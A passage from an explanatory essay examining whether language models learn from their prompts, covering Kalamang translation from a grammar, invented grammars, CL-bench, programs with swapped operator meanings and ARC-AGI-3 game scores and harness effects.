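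The explanations alone still doubled the score for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues suggest a simpler reason than learning from the grammar, which is that the explanations also contain Kalamang words. Across all the prompts they tried, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. The prompt that did best for its length fits this account. It supplied the five most relevant examples for each word to be translated, about 800 tokens in all, and scored 38.9 into Kalamang, more than the whole book did.

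The model learned to translate some Kalamang from the prompt, but little evidence remains that it learned from the grammar. It learned words and phrases from translated sentences, much as it would from ordinary demonstrations. This is still task learning, but a less impressive kind than reading a rule and applying it.

The scoring may hide some grammatical learning. A translation with the right words and the wrong endings shares most of its characters with the correct one, so ChrF++ barely penalizes the mistake. Aycock and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model could tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words out of order. The model again did worse with the explanations than with the examples, by up to 18 points. The best prompt combined the examples with a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order. Grammatical information could help, but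 not as Visser had written it, for linguists rather than people learning to speak the language. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) adds speakers' judgments to the automatic scores and again finds that a model translates better with example sentences than with the full grammar, and about as well as a linguist.

### A grammar without examples

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, removed the example sentences altogether. Their prompts contained a formal grammar that defines two languages at once. Each rule gives a pattern in the first language and the matching pattern in the second. They illustrate the idea with English and Japanese:

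verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩

verb → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

object → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩

Applying the three rules to "open the box" gives "hako wo akemasu". The experiment itself used two new languages with made-up words, so no model could have seen them in training. The grammar also produced the correct translation of every sentence, so the researchers could count only exact matches as correct.

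OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew toward the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It also did worse on sentences of more than 20 words.

The two results are compatible, although Petty and colleagues present theirs as evidence against Aycock and colleagues. Aycock and colleagues gave a 2024 model prose written for linguists, while Petty and colleagues gave a stronger model rules that a computer program could carry out. Together, the results suggest that a model can use a grammar that is explicit enough and not too long.

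GPT-5's mistakes also say something about what went wrong. The order of subject, verb and object made almost no difference, even when the second language put the object first and the subject last, as less than 1% of the world's languages do. A model falling back on familiar languages should have found that order hard. The commonest mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, inventing a word, or leaving one untranslated. GPT-5 seems to have had more trouble finding the right entry among thousands than applying the rules for combining them. (It also did worse in less common scripts, and failed almost completely in Hebrew with vowel marks, though the grammars were of the same kind.)

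### Invented laws and manuals

*CL-bench* tests the same ability on material closer to office work. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long texts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. To keep the necessary knowledge out of the models' training, the experts invented some material, such as a country's legal system or a programming language. They altered other material, for instance by changing scientific definitions. They also drew on obscure or very recent documents, such as the manual for a new product. Each text and its tasks took about 20 hours of work.

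To check for contamination, the researchers tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set, the best result among ten models, which averaged 17.2%.

The control shows that models need the contexts, but it doesn't quite show that the knowledge in them was new. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. One criterion requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* "as stated in Source 1". A model might remember the budget from training, but without the context it can't know what Source 1 reported, so it would fail the whole task. The share of individual criteria that GPT-5.1 could meet without the contexts would measure prior knowledge better, but the researchers report only the share of tasks solved.

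Scores have risen only slightly since. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 28.1% in July with GPT-5.1 and a more elaborate procedure. LLM Stats' *CL-bench Leaderboard* lists a newer model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5%. Neither figure comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

### Poor learning or missed requirements?

The models may have learned more from the contexts than a solving rate of 24% suggests. In Zhong and colleagues' run, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks.

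Such gaps are inevitable when a task counts as solved only if the model meets every criterion. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about half of the tasks with 16 criteria. At 76%, it would solve about 1%. GPT-5.1 did much better than that, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by exactly one criterion, and counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37%.

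Zhong and colleagues then sorted the criteria into two main kinds. Some concern the answer's content, and others, which they call specifications, concern local rules about its form or procedure. In one example, a model has to record anomalies in a stream of events. If an event number is missing, the context requires the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning", so a model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words fails.

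Specifications made up 55.4% of all criteria, but 75.3% of the ones that models missed in the near-miss tasks. The researchers traced 95.5% of the specifications to the prompt, mostly to explicit statements, so they were not arbitrary preferences of the people who wrote the test. Only 23.3% could be inferred from the question alone, and the model had to find the rest in a text of many thousands of words.

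One of Dou and colleagues' cases shows how strict the grading can be. GPT-5.2 was given data on an electron spiraling through a magnetic field and correctly computed the angle at which the electron had entered. The model still failed the task because it didn't explain why it had assumed a certain direction for the field or state the units of the position data.

If models overlook requirements, making them write the requirements down first should help. When Zhong and colleagues had the model list the requirements, its lists covered 94.4% of the specifications it would later be graded on. The model then wrote an answer and used the list to check and repair it. This raised the solving rate by 5.6 points, to 28.1%. Lists taken from other tasks lowered the score, so the benefit came from the particular requirements rather than the extra work.

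The modest size of the gain counts against the generous reading. A model with nearly all the requirements in front of it still failed 72% of the tasks. It must often have known a requirement and not met it, or got the content wrong. Dou and colleagues' analysis of errors points the same way. They found that 61.5% of GPT-5.1's failures involved misusing information from the context, compared with 35.3% that involved errors of format. (A failure could involve both.)

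The solving rate therefore greatly understates how much models take from a text, but missed formalities don't explain most of the failures. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so it is also unclear how low these scores are compared with human performance. A person who had to satisfy 16 conditions using a 60-page manual would also miss some.

### When plus means minus

Invented knowledge is sometimes easier to learn than altered knowledge, because nothing in training contradicts it. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested both with computer programs. They gave models a program in a small C-like language and formal rules for running it, then asked for the final value of every variable. Under an ordinary rule, v₁ + v₂ becomes the sum of the two values.

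One condition swaps the meanings of familiar symbols. Plus means subtract, minus means add, and "less than" means "greater than", so 7 + 2 is 5. Another condition replaces the symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in training data. Both conditions require the model to use the rules in the prompt, but only in the first do those rules contradict what the model learned about the symbols in training.

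A model could fail because it can't read the formal notation. The researchers checked this by having models match rules to plain-English descriptions, and most made almost no mistakes. They also wrote the rules in two ways: a coarse version with fewer, larger steps and a fine version with one rule for each tiny step. These are some of the results, in percent, for short programs written by people:

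| Model | Ordinary meanings (coarse rules) | New symbols (coarse rules) | Swapped (coarse rules) | Swapped (fine rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning in steps | 75 | 56 | 3 | 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 | 98 |

Llama followed the rules more than half the time when the symbols were new, so it could use them, but it almost never did when plus meant minus. These results show that the symbols' usual meanings interfered. Similarly, with the film reviews, the largest GPT-3 could learn arbitrary labels but not follow swapped ones.

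QwQ 32B followed the swapped meanings 71% of the time with one version of the rules and 7% with the other, so a single test can mislead. A model that couldn't override its training would have failed with both versions. The paper's title is too general, because although most of the 11 models relied on their training, Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly did on these programs.

Gemini was less accurate on longer, computer-generated programs, which had a median length of nearly 800 lines. With the coarse rules, it scored 69% for ordinary meanings, 49% for new symbols and 26% for swapped ones. Length alone lowered its accuracy by 31 points, and the conflict with training lowered it by another 43. The model may be able to follow an unfamiliar rule for only a limited number of steps. But swapping the symbols did not reduce Gemini's already low score when it had to write out every step of the short programs using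 the fine rules. It scored 32% with ordinary meanings and 35% with swapped ones.

The new symbols are a flawed control because models split each one into several tokens, which roughly doubled the length of the generated programs. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, fixed this by choosing symbols that take a single token each. They also made the task much simpler. The model only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, and name the rule it broke. With multiplication and division swapped, for example, "5 / 0" is harmless and "5 * 0" stops the program. The open models they tested still did especially badly when symbols had changed, and worse on longer programs. The need to keep track of many values therefore explains only part of the models' trouble in the earlier study.

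### Stated rules and unstated ones

When a prompt gives the plus sign a new meaning and the model uses it, the model isn't retrieving the usual meaning, which shows that the prompt can govern its behavior. But because the prompt stated the new rule in full, this doesn't show that the model could have found the rule itself, as task learning requires.

On *CL-bench*, models solved an average of only 11.8% of the tasks that required them to infer laws from data or work in a simulated environment. This suggests only weakly that finding rules is harder, because these tasks also had the longest contexts, averaging 16,700 tokens against 8,300 to 12,200 in the other categories, and all the models did worse on longer contexts. GPT-5.1 also solved 31.1% of the tasks that use experimental data, more than its average for the whole benchmark. Some of these tasks don't require finding a new law. In one,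 the model only had to calculate an angle for an electron in a magnetic field, using textbook physics.

In the Kalamang results, by contrast, the model benefited more from examples than from stated rules. The newer models that did well on Linguistics Olympiad problems also had to infer grammar from examples. Whether it is easier to follow a rule or to infer one evidently depends on the rule and on how the prompt presents it. In de Wynter's experiments, an explanation also mattered a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

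The invented languages of Petty and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison. One prompt would contain the grammar, and another would contain only translated sentences that the same grammar had produced, with every word of the test sentences among them. The difference would measure what it costs a model to infer the rules:

cost of inference = accuracy with the grammar − accuracy with translated sentences only

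GPT-5 scores nearly perfectly on small grammars, so small grammars are a good place to start. Any drop in its scores there would come from inferring the rules, not from applying them.

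## Can models work out a game that nobody explains?

A grammar book or a rulebook tells a model what to do. An animal in a laboratory has to find out what brings food by trying things. The closest equivalent for AI is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. (Text versions of rodent mazes also hid the goal from the model, but their instructions told it to repeat whatever brought a reward.)

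### Colored parts and hidden controls

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn it presses a key, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, depending on the game, and then sees the result. At launch, the prompt contained instructions for how to reply, but its only description of the game was "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

In a game called s5i5, clicking certain cells changes the length of colored parts or rotates them. Nobody tells the player which cells are controls or what arrangement completes the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes notes in which one model wrote that the control at column 59, row 11 lengthens the part in color 14, and that another shortens the part in color 9.

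Each game has several levels. The first is easy so that the player can learn how the game works, and random moves sometimes win it. In a game called ls20, they win the first level once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones, and random moves almost never win them.

### Why the score counts moves

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, as opposed to skill at any particular task. A chess program may play brilliantly after millions of practice games, but on this definition what matters is how little experience it needs to learn something new. ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by the number of actions a player takes in a game it has never seen:

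level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

Ten people tried each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one unusually short solution from dominating the result. Thinking does not lower the score, since only moves in the game count as actions.

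Counting moves helps distinguish a player that learns the game from one that simply tries everything. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that explores a game systematically and maps the states it reaches. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version, far more than the leading language models of the time. A score based only on completed levels would have made it look like a good learner.

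The scale is easy to misread at both ends. People can solve every game partly because the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten testers finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A model that finished every level but took five times the baseline number of actions would score only 4%, so a very low score doesn't prove that a model learned nothing.

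### Keeping the games out of training

The foundation had reason to worry about contamination. Its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, it presented the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or specifying which number stood for which color. The model still used the right colors in its reasoning, so it had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material, though not necessarily on the hidden test puzzles.

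ARC-AGI-3 avoids letters, digits, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". It also avoids games that resemble existing video games or each other. As a rough test, its designers checked whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, which would suggest the games were too similar.

They published 25 games and held back 110. Of the 110, 55 are "semi-private" games for testing commercial models. Those models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The other 55 are for a competition whose entries run without internet access. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

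### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the four leading models that the foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. The best scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Released or tested | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
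| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

In the standard setup, every model uses the same simple interface and can carry forward whatever notes it chooses. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer built for managing long conversations. The November figures for the standard setup come from two 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapted setup, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%.

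ARC Prize changed its standard prompt around June, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so the early scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. But the problem that post describes concerned GPT and Gemini models, and the Claude models improved just as dramatically.

Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 61.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples is apparently not enough when the player also has to find the examples by acting.

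The newest results come from the competition. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% in December.

### Did the software do the work?

Three explanations could account for the rise: help from the surrounding software, training on similar games, and better learning during play. The case for the software rests mainly on the difference between the two setups. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard one. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages its memory and tools.) These are some of ARC Prize's results for the model:

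| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already found a likely cause while testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

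This software gave the model a memory but no rules for any game. A monkey that forgot each trial as soon as it ended would have failed Harlow's test, but we wouldn't say that a normal monkey's memory solves the problems for it. Constantin's title is therefore too strong. A model can learn from a prompt only if the relevant material stays there, and the standard setup removed some of it.

Other software contributes more than memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet distinguishes general settings open to every user from software built for the benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, in which models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable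 5, the system scored about 99% on the public games, compared with 4.9% for Opus 4.8 alone in ARC Prize's test. The 99% figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

A method like this doesn't give away the rules of a game, but its designers may have chosen it because it suits games they have played. They could unintentionally pass on what they know, much as von Osten did to Hans. *ARC-AGI-3* reports on special software that researchers developed on three public games before seeing the rest. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another game.

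High scores on public games are especially weak evidence of learning. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A model with a manual may still be learning from its prompt, but it does not have to discover the rules.

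To test whether the content of the model's memory matters, researchers could keep the adapted setup but replace the model's saved reasoning with reasoning from a different game. The score should fall sharply if the content matters, but much of the benefit should remain if the software helps in some other way, such as by encouraging the model to plan.

### Had the models practiced on similar games?

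A developer could generate thousands of grid games and train a model to play them. The hidden games would still be new to the model, but its training would have taught it what such games tend to involve. *ARC-AGI-3* counts this as a form of overfitting. The foundation tries to exclude it from the official leaderboard, but can't inspect how companies train their models.

There is little direct evidence. Anthropic did not explain how Opus 5 raised the record about fourfold in July. The Decoder suggested targeted training data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as plausible causes. That is a reasonable guess, but general training in coding or tool use could also have helped.

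GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.4%. These gaps could come from familiarity with the public games or from the greater difficulty of the hidden ones, so they do not show whether the models relied on memorized skills. Near-perfect scores on the hidden games make it unlikely that the models had memorized particular solutions, unless those games leaked, but the models could still have practiced on other games of the same type.

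The competition reduces the risk of a leak because its entries run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model. The entry tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, so what it knew about each game came from playing it. But one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Running the entry on the same hidden games with and without those weights would show how much that training contributed.

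A fuller experiment would measure how the number of training games affects performance on new ones. Researchers would train copies of one open model on 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 invented games, with the same total amount of practice, and test each copy on two groups of hidden games, one similar to the training games and one built on unrelated rules. If scores improved only on the similar games, the model would have learned a family of games. If scores improved on both groups, it would have learned something more general about how to investigate an unfamiliar game.

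### What the moves reveal

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is the best evidence of learning during play. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it can't have been trying everything. ARC Prize had expected models to explore far more than people even in games they solved, but found that leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood the rules.

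The comparison with people needs some care. Testers earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little financial reason to use fewer. OpenAI notes, though, that the models aren't told how the test scores them either. The 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human attempt cost roughly $13 plus any bonus.

A low number of moves is also ambiguous, because a player that learns very fast and a player that already knows the game will both finish quickly. The designers estimated how many actions each level takes when the player already understands it, which makes it possible to measure exploration separately:

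exploration = actions on the first attempt − actions needed by a player who knows the game

A model that discovers the rules as it plays should spend extra moves at the start of a game and again whenever a new rule appears, while a model that already knows the game should need almost no extra moves at any point. Move-by-move records of the hidden games would allow this test, but averages over whole levels don't show when the extra moves occur.

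The large effect of memory also suggests learning rather than retrieval. A model that had stored the solution to a game in its weights would have less need to remember what happened earlier in play. But even a player who knows all the rules may need to remember where a hidden object is or what it was planning. Erasing the memory only between levels would separate this use of memory from learning the rules. The positions from the old level no longer matter, but the rules carry over, so a model that had been learning them should need extra moves to rediscover them.

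Astra's own records suggest that it was learning rules. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and patrols as it met them, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is more like experimenting than recalling an answer. However, the result reflects the model together with its tools, and the human testers could not run code.

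### An animal that arrives already trained

Training on similar games and learning during play can both be part of the explanation. Like Harlow's experienced monkeys, a model may start with useful habits, such as trying each control once, watching what changes and looking for matching shapes. None of these habits alone reveals that clicking the cell at column 59, row 11 lengthens the part in color 14. If the model discovers this by clicking and uses it later, it has learned it during the game, even if its ability to investigate came entirely from training.

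The human testers had relevant experience too. The foundation chose them without regard to puzzle-solving skill, but many had presumably played video games, and all had spent years handling objects. It would be unfair to count a model's earlier practice against it and ignore theirs. We don't yet know how far the model's ability extends beyond the practice that produced it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 always respond to a move in the same way and always have a definite way to win. Testing the same models on unexplained tasks where actions have random effects, or where success is a matter of degree, would show whether they have learned to investigate or only to play this kind of game.
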